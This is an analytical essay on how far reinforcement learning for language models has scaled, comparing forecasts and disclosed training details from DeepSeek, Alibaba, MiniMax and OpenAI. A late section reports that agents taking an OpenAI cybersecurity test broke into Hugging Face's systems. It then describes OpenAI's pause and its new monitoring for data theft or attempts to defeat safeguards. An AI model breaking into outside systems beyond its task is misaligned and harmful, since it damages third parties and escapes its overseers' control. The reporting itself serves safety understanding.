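Vladimir Nesov had estimated that developers would need about two years to do RL with verifiers well. He had a different explanation for the faster progress of 2025, which he thought plausibly came from RL compute rapidly catching up with pretraining compute, a gain each company can make only once. He thought RL had nearly caught up for Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5.

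Suppose pretraining a model takes 100 units of hardware time and RL takes 3. Raising RL to 100 units multiplies it about 33-fold, but total use rises only from 103 to 200. A company could get the extra hardware time by moving machines from other work. A second 33-fold increase would take RL to 3,300 units and the total to 3,400, which is 17 times as much hardware. If the largest training runs grow 3.5-fold a year, as Greenblatt expected, growing 17-fold takes more than two years.

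How close RL is to catching up with pretraining depends on whether one counts operations or hardware time. During RL, a model spends much of its time generating text one token at a time, and the chips mostly wait for data to arrive from memory. A comment on the LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives an example in which the chips use about 12% of their arithmetic capacity during RL, compared with around 40% in pretraining. If the two stages took equal hardware time, RL would therefore perform only about 30% as many operations. Its operation count would have to roughly triple to match pretraining's, even though RL already took up half the hardware time. Nesov acknowledged that newer hardware could add some room for growth by running RL more efficiently.

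Nesov estimated that if the acceleration stopped soon, it would move the longer trend forward by less than a year in total. The doubling times Greenblatt gave in August are consistent with this. At one doubling every 135 days, a year contains 2.7 doublings, which would take 568 days at the historical rate of 210 days each. A year at the faster pace therefore puts models about 200 days ahead of the historical trend.

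That estimate now looks too low. In 2026, Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at about 3.5 months, which gives 3.4 doublings and a lead of nearly 12 months over the historical rate. Any further acceleration in 2026 would push the lead past Nesov's limit. The gain could still be a one-time gain, but it would have to be larger than he thought.

Nesov and Greenblatt both thought RL was already driving progress, but they drew different lessons from 2025. The recent pace is a fair guide to the next few years if advances keep replacing one another, but it is misleading if RL was catching up with pretraining, because RL can then grow only as fast as the hardware. Nesov also argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that funding cannot sustain the current growth in compute beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. The comment on hardware use predicts that the slope in the data will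 change once RL matches pretraining in scale, and that the new slope will start to become visible only in 2026 and 2027.

### What would count against the argument

The "priced in" argument can easily fit any result. If progress stays on trend, the argument was right; if it speeds up, one of the rare breakthroughs has happened; and if it slows down, the supply of advances has run out. Greenblatt explicitly allowed for all three. His argument can fail only if he specifies the trend in advance and how far a result must be from it to count against the argument.

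He did this for GPT-5 in July, which makes his case stronger than the usual after-the-fact explanation. But the comparison still depends heavily on which trend is used. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, about four months after o3's 1.5 hours, implies a doubling time of about six and a half months. This is much slower than the four-month trend he used in July and slightly faster than the 210-day trend he cited in August.

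Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more systematic test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures, including METR's time horizon. The best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

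This is a problem for the strongest version of Greenblatt's argument, because reasoning models looked like a big advance to insiders and did steepen the trend. The steeper slope also counts against a simple version of Nesov's account, in which progress jumps and then returns to its old rate. It doesn't rule out a gradual catch-up, because Epoch fitted one line to all the reasoning models, and a single line can't show whether progress had begun to slow among the latest ones.

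Epoch's result also can't show what agentic training contributed, because developers began using more RL, more compute at run time and long written reasoning within the same few months, and Epoch could not separate their effects. Greenblatt's steady trend can't show it either, since progress would look just as steady if single-turn training and longer reasoning had produced all of it. Developers' records would seriously weaken his view that agentic training was already part of the trend if they showed almost no such training before mid-2025.

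## The view that reinforcement learning gives falling returns on longer tasks

On Nesov's account, companies could scale up RL cheaply only until it used about as much hardware as pretraining. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, is more pessimistic about how much the extra compute improves models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, first published in October 2025, he estimates that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to bring the same gain as a hundredfold increase in run-time compute. Run-time compute is the compute a model uses while working on a problem, and it grows mainly when the model writes longer reasoning.

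His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. They plot the model's score on AIME, an American school maths competition, against RL compute in one chart and run-time compute in the other. Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width.

| What grows a hundredfold | Score before | Score after | Gain per tenfold increase |
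|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute | about 33% | about 66% | 16.5 points |
| Run-time compute | about 20% | about 80% | 30 points |

Going from 20% to 80% at 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute takes 60/16.5 = 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much compute. Ord gets 10,000 because he reads the RL line as half as steep as the run-time line, or 15 points per tenfold increase, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders can't measure the slopes well enough to choose between the two figures.

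If the slope is half as steep, ten times as much RL raises the score about as much as three times as much reasoning at run time. A longer chart from the o3 launch fits this. The score rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in compute, an average of about 15.5 points each. But the last increase comes from o3 rather than o1, and Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guessed that o3 started from a newer pretrained model, so the chart may mix the effect of compute with other improvements.

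These charts show results on single-answer maths. For software, Ord notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on SWE-bench. This would fit his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, but he has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison can't test the rule.

Ord calculates that RL compute would have to grow about a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Dwarkesh Patel, who writes and hosts a podcast about AI, quotes this figure in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Ord assumes that such an improvement takes a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, and that this is worth a thousandfold increase in compute at run time. The calculation also takes RL to need twice as many tenfold increases as run time does, which turns three into six. If RL needed only one and a half times as many, the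 answer would be about 32,000, so a modest error in this ratio can change the result by a factor of about 30.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve results on problems a model can already solve, but points out that RL also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of run-time compute, including many of METR's. A comparison of slopes does not capture this benefit. If an agent never learns to recover from a failed test, giving it 400 turns instead of 40 may just produce more failed edits.

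### One bit per rollout

Ord had proposed a reason for poor returns earlier that month, in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model learns the correct token after each prediction. Identifying one token out of about 65,000 takes 16 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Late in pretraining, the model can already guess much of the text, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is.

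Suppose a single-patch rollout for the invoicing bug takes 5,000 tokens and a repository rollout takes 500,000. A million training tokens is then enough for 200 single-patch rollouts, which provide at most 200 bits, or 2 repository rollouts, which provide at most 2 bits.

The model gets the full bit only if it passes half the time. At a success rate *p*, the average information in a score is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

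At a 1% success rate, a pass is rare and so carries 6.6 bits of information, while each failure carries only about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08 bits per rollout.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per million tokens, 5,000-token rollouts | Bits per million tokens, 500,000-token rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 200 | 2 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 94 | 0.94 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 16 | 0.16 |

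Long tasks are usually harder too, so an agent may complete fewer attempts and also learn less from each one. Moving from short tasks that it passes half the time to long ones that it passes 1% of the time cuts the yield from 200 bits to 0.16, a factor of more than 1,200. At a 1% pass rate, GRPO with eight attempts per task would have no successes in 92% of groups, and those groups would provide no training signal.

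For tasks at the edge of o3's ability in METR's tests, Ord guesses that a rollout takes about a million output tokens. RL would then supply around a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

That ratio doesn't by itself explain the shallow line in OpenAI's chart. If RL always got a millionth as much information per token, the curve would shift right on a logarithmic axis and keep its slope. The slope falls only if RL gets less information per token as training goes on, as it does when rollouts grow longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the steps, and a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. The argument is therefore stronger against training on ever-longer tasks than against more training at a fixed length.

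### Whether a few bits are enough

Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits, that partial scores could supply more than one bit, and that some bits are worth more than others. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who at first agreed with Ord, builds on the last point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He argues that most of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a sentence, has little to do with completing any particular task, while the score at the end of a rollout concerns only task completion.

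Millidge observes that RL can bring strong gains in as few as ten training steps. He also reports that it works better than fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, even though fine-tuning gives feedback on every token and should win easily if bits per token decided the outcome. He calls his explanation speculative, but the comparison is a serious problem for any forecast based only on counting bits.

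He still thinks the shortage of bits limits what RL can do. RL can make a small, precise change to a model that can already almost do a task, but it can't teach a language from scratch. Millidge endorses Patel's point that pretraining must first raise the pass rate to a useful level. For long tasks, developers therefore add "mid-training", in which the model learns to predict examples of agent-like work until it succeeds often enough for RL to begin.

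Ord explains RL's success by arguing that it teaches narrow skills in depth but does little for breadth. He lists software engineering among the subjects that companies chose to train for. On his account, the lack of information gives more reason to doubt that agentic training on software will improve other skills than to expect software agents to stall.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the value of extra bits on agentic tasks. It compared a score given only at the end with rewards that included at least three checkable signals along the way. The added signals helped about as much as having 1.4 to 2.1 times as many rollouts per task. Three independent pass-or-fail signals could provide three or more times as many bits, so the benefit was smaller than the possible increase in bits.

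### Percentages as a measure of returns

A score on a fixed exam can't go above 100%, so returns measured in percentage points must eventually fall, whatever happens to the model's ability. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how much the unit can matter, though it tested an agent that plays a game, not a language model. The agent's average game score did not improve smoothly with training compute, but its Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess, rose by a steady amount for each tenfold increase in compute.

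*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo for language-model agents, though it studies compute at run time rather than in training. Its baseline is repeated independent attempts. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to come from the first side, and ten-to-one odds correspond to 400 Elo points. An agent that gains less than 400 points from ten times as many tokens is therefore using them less efficiently than ten independent attempts would, provided something can pick out the best attempt.

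Ord's comparison also holds when success is measured in odds instead of percentages. Going from one success in three to two in three raises the odds from 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of 4. Going from 20% to 80% raises them from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. Because 16 is 4 × 4, the second change takes two successive 100-fold increases in RL compute, which is again a 10,000-fold increase in total.

The unit is a bigger problem when someone uses the maths chart to forecast software work. The chart doesn't show how many AIME points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, so 15 points per tenfold increase could mean slow or fast progress for an agent.

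Greenblatt's forecast of steady gains per tenfold increase in compute has the same shape as Ord's charts, which show a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis. Such a line means falling returns per unit of compute, because each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Greenblatt and Ord disagree about how large the gains are and how long companies can pay for them. With the 3.5-fold yearly growth in compute that Greenblatt expected, a tenfold increase takes about 1.8 years. On Ord's slope, that growth would add around 8 points a year on the maths test, not counting any improvement in methods.

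### What fitted curves show

Patel complained in December 2025 that RL had "no well fit publicly known trend". For maths, one had appeared two months earlier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to find out how the pass rate on held-out problems changes with RL compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

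*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the pass rate after compute *C*, *R*₀ is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, *B* is 1 and *C*_mid is 1,000 hours. The pass rate is 24% after 100 hours, 40% after 1,000, 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000. The first two tenfold increases each add 16 points, and the third adds 3. Someone who saw only the first three results would draw a straight line through them and expect 73% after 100,000 hours.

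In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), an S-shaped curve and a straight line both fit the measured results over the range of compute tested. A straight-line trend over two or three tenfold increases in compute therefore isn't evidence that the gains will continue.

In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. This was single-turn training, in which a model with 8 billion parameters gave one answer to each maths problem. They also found similarly predictable curves when training on maths and code together, but left multi-turn and agentic training to future work. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same type of curve to theorem proving, which also isn't work on a software repository.

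The ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. In the finished recipe, ScaleRL, removing the extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, so the benefit depended on the other training choices. A much larger model had a higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute. The curve describes a fixed model and fixed training data, and developers change both between releases.

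ScaleRL also affects Ord's estimate of the slope. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used. If better methods doubled the slope in OpenAI's chart, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times. Khatri and colleagues also tested raising the limit on an answer from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. The longer rollouts gave the model less information per token, as Ord would predict, and progress was slower at first, but the performance ceiling was higher.

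For agentic training, He and colleagues fitted curves to the amount of training data rather than to total RL compute. They separately varied the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of rollouts for each pairing of task and environment. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate, and fitted

*L* = *L*∞ + *K* *D*^(−α)

where *D* is the amount of one kind of data and *L*∞ is a floor that more of it can't remove. A floor on the loss is a ceiling on the success rate. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. For an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks, with SWE-bench Verified as the test, they found:

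| What grows tenfold | α | Cut in the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.39 | 59% |
| Tasks | 0.24 | 42% |
| Rollouts per pairing | 0.10 | 21% |

Adding new environments, or "worlds", helped most. For software, these are repositories the model had not trained on. Adding tasks did almost nothing when there were few environments. The total number of rollouts stayed fixed in both cases, so compute hardly changed. Adding rollouts to the same pairings of environment and task used up to 32 times as many tokens and helped least.

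The models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the exponents may not hold for frontier models. But the ranking was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and task type that He and colleagues tried. In one comparison, two runs with the same number of tokens and training operations ended 14 percentage points apart because their data was divided differently. If larger models behave similarly, returns will fall much as Ord expects for a company that keeps rerunning the same repositories, and more slowly for one that keeps adding new ones.

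## Which kind of training the developers have scaled

Outsiders can tell whether a company keeps adding new repositories only if it publishes details of its training. Companies that release their models' weights often publish task counts too, and sometimes hardware hours. OpenAI reported a tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, but didn't give the absolute amounts or list the tasks.

A company can multiply its RL compute without putting a model in a working environment, so evidence of how much RL it does doesn't show which kind it does.

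### DeepSeek-R1 and its bug fixes

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it is the best-documented case of single-turn training at scale. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, list the questions that they used for RL:

| Subject | Questions | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation |
| Code | 17,000 | A program or a corrected program |
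| Science | 22,000 | One option from several |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number |
| General helpfulness | 66,000 | A response, scored by a second model |

Most of the code questions were contest problems, but about 8,000 were bugs from real GitHub issues. (The table lists 17,000 code questions in total, while the text lists 17,000 contest problems "along with" the 8,000 bugs, so the total may be 25,000.) Each bug came with a description of the issue, the faulty source code and a set of failing unit tests, and a correct answer had to make all the tests pass.

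R1 could not use tools, so these tasks resembled the version of the invoicing bug in which dates.py is pasted into the prompt. DeepSeek was already applying RL to real software in January 2025, but only to repairs that the model made in a single patch. Someone who read only that R1 had "trained on GitHub issues" could easily have mistaken it for an agent.

DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. It trained the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base with RL, without first fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions and 16 attempts, or rollouts, per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, so each rollout averaged a little over a minute of GPU time, including the time spent updating the model.

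DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, ran RL, fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples and ran RL again. Nearly all of the 800,000 samples were single exchanges, which Guo and colleagues noted might limit R1 in longer conversations.

All of this, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the pretraining of the underlying model at 2,664,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, so R1's additional training took about 5.5% as many. V3's own post-training, which followed pretraining and the extension of its context window, took only 5,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.2%. DeepSeek thus increased post-training roughly 29-fold between two models released about a month apart, and could have increased it another 18-fold before it matched pretraining. Greenblatt's premise that RL compute had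 room to grow was clearly true of DeepSeek.

The question counts also affect the estimate by Barnett and colleagues that good environments would take around 10,000 years of human work. They assumed R1 was trained on 600,000 maths problems, but that figure is the number of reasoning samples in R1's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek collected those samples by having an earlier version of the model answer each question several times and keeping the correct answers, so one question could supply several samples. The list of RL questions has about 80,000 on reasoning subjects, although R1-Zero's step count and its reported 1.6 passes through the data imply about 208,000. With their other assumptions unchanged, the scale-up would take roughly 800 to 2,000 years of work, instead of the 6,000 they calculated before rounding up.

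### What R1's scores suggest about other companies

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with several other models, including V3, the finished chat model built on the same base:

| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | Codeforces rating (contest programming) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | 1134 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 2029 | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 759 | 38.8% |
| o1 | 79.2% | 2061 | 48.9% |
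| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0% | 717 | 50.8% |

R1 scored twice as high as V3 in maths but fixed only 36 more of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of R1's training, because R1 started from V3-Base and V3 had its own fine-tuning. The gains between R1's intermediate versions were similarly modest. Its SWE-bench Verified score was 39.6% after the first fine-tuning, 44.6% after the first round of RL, 45.6% after the second fine-tuning, which included some program repair, and 49.2% after the final RL.

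Guo and colleagues wrote that the gain was small because they had not applied large-scale RL extensively to software engineering tasks, which took so long to evaluate that they slowed RL down. They described the amount of related RL data as "very limited" and expected the next version to do better.

OpenAI's results follow the same pattern. From GPT-4o to o1, the maths score rose by 70 points and the SWE-bench Verified score by 10. OpenAI may also have concentrated on single-turn tasks, but this is an inference from the scores, which would also be consistent with o1 having trained on repositories and learned little from them.

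Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as R1 and o1 on software issues but far worse at maths and contest programming. Its small lead on software issues means little, since DeepSeek used the Agentless harness and took o1's score from OpenAI's reports. Even GPT-4o's score of 38.8% differs from the 33.2% that OpenAI published for it with Agentless in 2024. But Anthropic had evidently reached the same level on repository issues without a model that was strong at contests. It may have used agentic training, more code in pretraining, or fine-tuning on examples of software work, and the scores don't show which.

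The evidence about o3 is weaker. OpenAI's comparison with o1 doesn't list the training tasks, and Greenblatt had only indirect evidence that they included a lot of software. Even a published compute total may not show how much went to RL. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million GPU-hours for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, but does not divide them between pretraining and RL.

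Nesov's estimate that RL had nearly caught up with pretraining for xAI's Grok 4 is also about the amount of RL. If he is right, xAI had already done most of the scaling that DeepSeek still had room to do. Grok 4 would then be an important test of what a large amount of RL can do, but it would test agentic training only if the tasks were interactive.

### Agentic training at scale by mid-2025

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, trained its M1 model by RL for three weeks in mid-2025. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, the run used 512 GPUs, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, and cost $0.53 million. That is about 1.75 times the GPU-hours DeepSeek had used for R1 and R1-Zero together, on the same type of chip. These figures don't show how much of the RL was agentic.

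Alibaba was more specific about the kind of training when it released Qwen3-Coder in July 2025. Its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes "long-horizon RL (Agent RL)" on real-world tasks, in which the model uses tools over many turns. Alibaba said the key challenge was supplying environments, and it built a system that could run 20,000 of them at once on its own cloud service.

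Those 20,000 were running copies, so if the model made eight attempts at each task, the system could work on 2,500 different tasks at a time. Alibaba may also have used the system's full capacity only briefly. But a company would not build such a system for a small experiment, and the training was explicitly for software agents.

Qwen3-Coder's performance as an agent can't be credited to agentic RL alone. The Decoder's *Qwen3-Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date* reports that Alibaba trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, after an older model had cleaned and rewritten the data. Still, the announcement shows that at least one large developer had begun to scale agentic software training by July 2025, before GPT-5 came out.

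### DeepSeek's change of direction

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had done much of what it said R1 lacked. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of the compute used for pretraining. If that refers to V3's original pretraining, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 times R1's total. It may have been higher, because DeepSeek does not specify which pretraining it counted and had since trained the model on another 944 billion tokens to change how it handles long texts.

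The paper lists 85,267 agent tasks:

| Type of task | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | 59% |
| Repairing code in a repository | 24,667 | 29% |
| Solving problems with a code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% |
| Other work with tools | 4,417 | 5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 had about three times as many repository repair tasks as R1 had bug fixes, and the new tasks ran in real environments, but most of V3.2's agent tasks involved searching the web. The table leaves out the maths and other single-answer questions that V3.2 trained on, and it counts tasks rather than rollouts or compute, so we can't use it to calculate the share of RL that went to software agents. Repository rollouts are much longer than maths answers, so even if they were a small share of the tasks, they could have used a large share of the compute.

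To get the repository tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of GitHub issues with their fixes and used a version of its own model to set up a software environment for each one. It kept an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't make any passing test fail. This check removes broken environments, but it can't detect tests that are too weak, such as ones that check only one of the cases the fix should handle.

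For the 4,417 general tasks, a model built almost everything, including 1,827 environments. It collected data, wrote tools for using the data, wrote a task with a solution and a verifier, and then made the task harder in rounds. In one example, the agent has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or a restaurant, and an expensive hotel on the second day lowers the limit on meal spending. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can easily check one. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

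DeepSeek's models helped build environments sooner than Greenblatt's account might suggest. He thought a model would need a 24-hour time horizon to do such work alone. DeepSeek's models were far short of that, but they produced large numbers of usable environments under a procedure that people had designed. This fits his expectation that help from models would come gradually.

DeepSeek also had to change when its model discards its reasoning. R1 discarded earlier reasoning when a second message arrived, which does no harm if the model answers only once. But an agent gets a new message every time a tool returns output, so in the invoicing example it would have to work out the date calculation again after every command. V3.2 keeps its reasoning until the user sends a new message.

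At first, DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and examples of tool use without reasoning, but it needed a model that did both. It prompted the model to call tools while reasoning. This worked only occasionally, but it produced some successful rollouts for RL to reinforce.

### How single-turn and agentic training fit together

For V3.2, DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialist models for "programming" and "agentic coding", as well as for maths, logic, agentic search and general agentic tasks. It fine-tuned the final model on examples the specialists generated, then trained it for thousands more RL steps on reasoning, agent tasks and general helpfulness. It mixed these in one stage because training on them one after another can make a model lose earlier skills.

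DeepSeek kept using single-turn training alongside agentic training. It also released a variant, V3.2-Speciale, trained only on reasoning data and with a weaker penalty for long answers. Scaling up single-turn training still improved results, as Speciale's Codeforces rating was 2701, compared with 2386 for the main model. But Speciale was more expensive to run because it used 77,000 tokens per problem instead of 42,000.

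Training with more compute also required a more stable method. DeepSeek generated rollouts in large batches and split each batch into several updates, so by the later updates the model had changed since it generated the rollouts. For V3.2, DeepSeek ignored failed rollouts that had become too unlikely under the updated model, because learning from them could destabilise training. It also stopped dividing GRPO's advantages by the standard deviation, which had biased training towards tasks that nearly always pass or nearly always fail. With two successes in eight attempts, a success now counts for +0.75 and a failure for −0.25. Such fixes are a plausible reason for Nesov's view that developers needed a couple of years to learn to do RL well.

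V3.2 solved 73.1% of SWE-bench Verified, 24 points more than R1. The gap doesn't show how much agentic training helped, because V3.2 also had more training of other kinds and ran in DeepSeek's own agent harness, while R1 ran in Agentless. Longer reasoning at run time doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, because V3.2 scored between 72% and 74% across several harnesses, including when its extended reasoning was switched off.

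*DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports scores for other companies' models, and Claude's pattern of strengths and weaknesses had hardly changed since R1's paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Codeforces rating of 1480, against GPT-5's 2537, but slightly outscored it on SWE-bench Verified, 77.2% to 74.9%. On BrowseComp, a test of web search, Claude got 24.1% and GPT-5 54.9%. Anthropic may have trained Claude more on repositories than on search or contests. If so, "agentic training" is too broad a category for predicting which company will lead in software, since even among the leading models, skill at search doesn't seem to go with skill at repair.

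DeepSeek changed the order of its training stages for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It again trained specialists in areas such as maths, coding, agent work and following instructions, first by fine-tuning and then with GRPO. It then combined them through on-policy distillation, in which one model writes its own responses and its token probabilities are adjusted towards those of the specialists. The specialists still had to learn from scores, but the last stage avoids the shortage of information that Ord described because distillation gives feedback on every token.

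V4 can also handle rollouts of up to a million tokens. V3.2's limit was 128,000, which more than 20% of the cases in one search test exceeded. At a million tokens, V4's larger version needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for the stored record of earlier text, so the same amount of memory could hold about ten times as many rollouts of that length. DeepSeek also built one system for running RL with million-token contexts and another for agents' environments, neither of which would have been much use for short maths answers.

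DeepSeek was not the only developer adapting its methods to long tasks by then, as the GLM-5.2 team's return to PPO shows.

### The disclosed figures side by side

The most comparable figures are below. An empty cell means that there is no comparable figure for that model.

| Model | Release | Post-training GPU-hours | As a share of pretraining | Agentic tasks | Environments at once | Stages after pretraining |
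|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 5,000 | 0.2% | | | Fine-tuning, RL |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 147,000 | 5.5% | None listed | | Fine-tuning, RL, fine-tuning, RL |
| MiniMax-M1 | Mid-2025 | 258,000 (RL only) | | | | |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | | | | 20,000 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | | Over 10% | 85,267 | | RL for specialists, fine-tuning on their output, mixed RL |
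| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | | | | | Fine-tuning and RL for specialists, distillation |

R1's total includes R1-Zero and about 5,000 GPU-hours for generating examples. The shares for V3 and R1 are based on hardware time, and V3.2's is based on cost. All three would probably be lower if measured in operations, because RL uses a chip's arithmetic capacity less fully than pretraining does.

DeepSeek's RL share roughly doubled in 2025, if "over 10%" means only slightly over. It grew more slowly than in the single step from V3 to R1, and RL could still grow up to tenfold before matching pretraining. Companies may therefore have been at different stages of Nesov's one-time catch-up. xAI could have been close to the end in mid-2025 while DeepSeek was still near the beginning in December.

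### What OpenAI revealed when it paused

OpenAI disclosed more about the role of RL in its training when it paused some RL after a security incident. In the summer of 2026, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response. The company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

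Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI was evidently planning to keep improving Astra by RL after its release, so RL was no longer just a final stage before launch.

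The rules that OpenAI introduced are better evidence about the kind of training, because a company that trained only on single answers would have no tool actions to monitor. OpenAI now requires monitoring for "all RL training and evaluations involving tools" on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Automated investigators check the tool actions and the full sequence of activity for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. Before the incident, OpenAI considered its frontier RL runs among its riskiest work because they could combine advanced models with tools and network access.

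The pause on running code would be weaker evidence by itself, because single-turn training on software also has to run the model's code to score a patch. A stricter rule on untrusted code would therefore affect both kinds of training.

Monitoring also increases the compute needed for tool-using training. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as running the model being monitored, so the same hardware would produce about 17% fewer rollouts. The monitoring requirement doesn't apply to training without tools, so safety requirements have modestly increased the compute that agentic training needs by comparison.

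OpenAI doesn't say in its posts how much of its RL was agentic, or how much of the agentic RL involved software. The "largest" run was the largest RL run, but not necessarily the largest training run of any kind. OpenAI also uses RL to train models to be honest and to discourage them from exploiting faulty scoring or taking harmful actions, so not all of the RL was meant to make models more capable.

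### How far the premise held

By early 2025, DeepSeek had scaled only single-turn training, by its own account. OpenAI had probably done the same for o1, but this was doubtful for o3. There was already reason to doubt that every developer had scaled only single-turn training, because Anthropic had matched R1 and o1 on repository issues by some other method.

By late 2025, at least two important developers had scaled agentic training. Alibaba had built infrastructure for it by July, and DeepSeek had tens of thousands of repository tasks by December. Companies may still have put most of their RL compute into single answers.

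By 2026, developers had scaled agentic training as well as single-turn training. DeepSeek was training agent specialists, and OpenAI was running enough RL with tools to need standing rules for it. Someone who still expects a jump would have to argue that agentic training remained too small or that its environments were too poor.

The records are less decisive about Greenblatt's view that agentic training was already part of the trend in the first half of 2025. DeepSeek's lack of agentic training in January is only slight evidence against his view, because OpenAI and Anthropic were the leaders in software agents. For those two companies in those months, the evidence on both sides is still mostly test scores and rumour.

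## Why single-turn training came first: time, money and environments

DeepSeek attributed R1's small gains in software partly to slow evaluation. A developer who wanted to train a software agent in 2024 also had to pay more for each attempt and had too few repositories to train in. Maths had none of these problems, so it made sense to start there, even for a company that mainly wanted to sell coding tools.

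### Waiting for the slowest attempt

A maths rollout takes about as long as the model needs to write its answer, but a repository rollout also has to wait for the environment to start and for every command to finish. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed the stages of training a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on SWE-bench tasks, using 32 GPUs and batches of 128. When every environment worked, each round of training took 366 seconds on average. Generating the model's output took 54% of that time, updating the model 23% and starting the environments 15%. When some environments timed out, the average rose to 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78% of the rollout stage.

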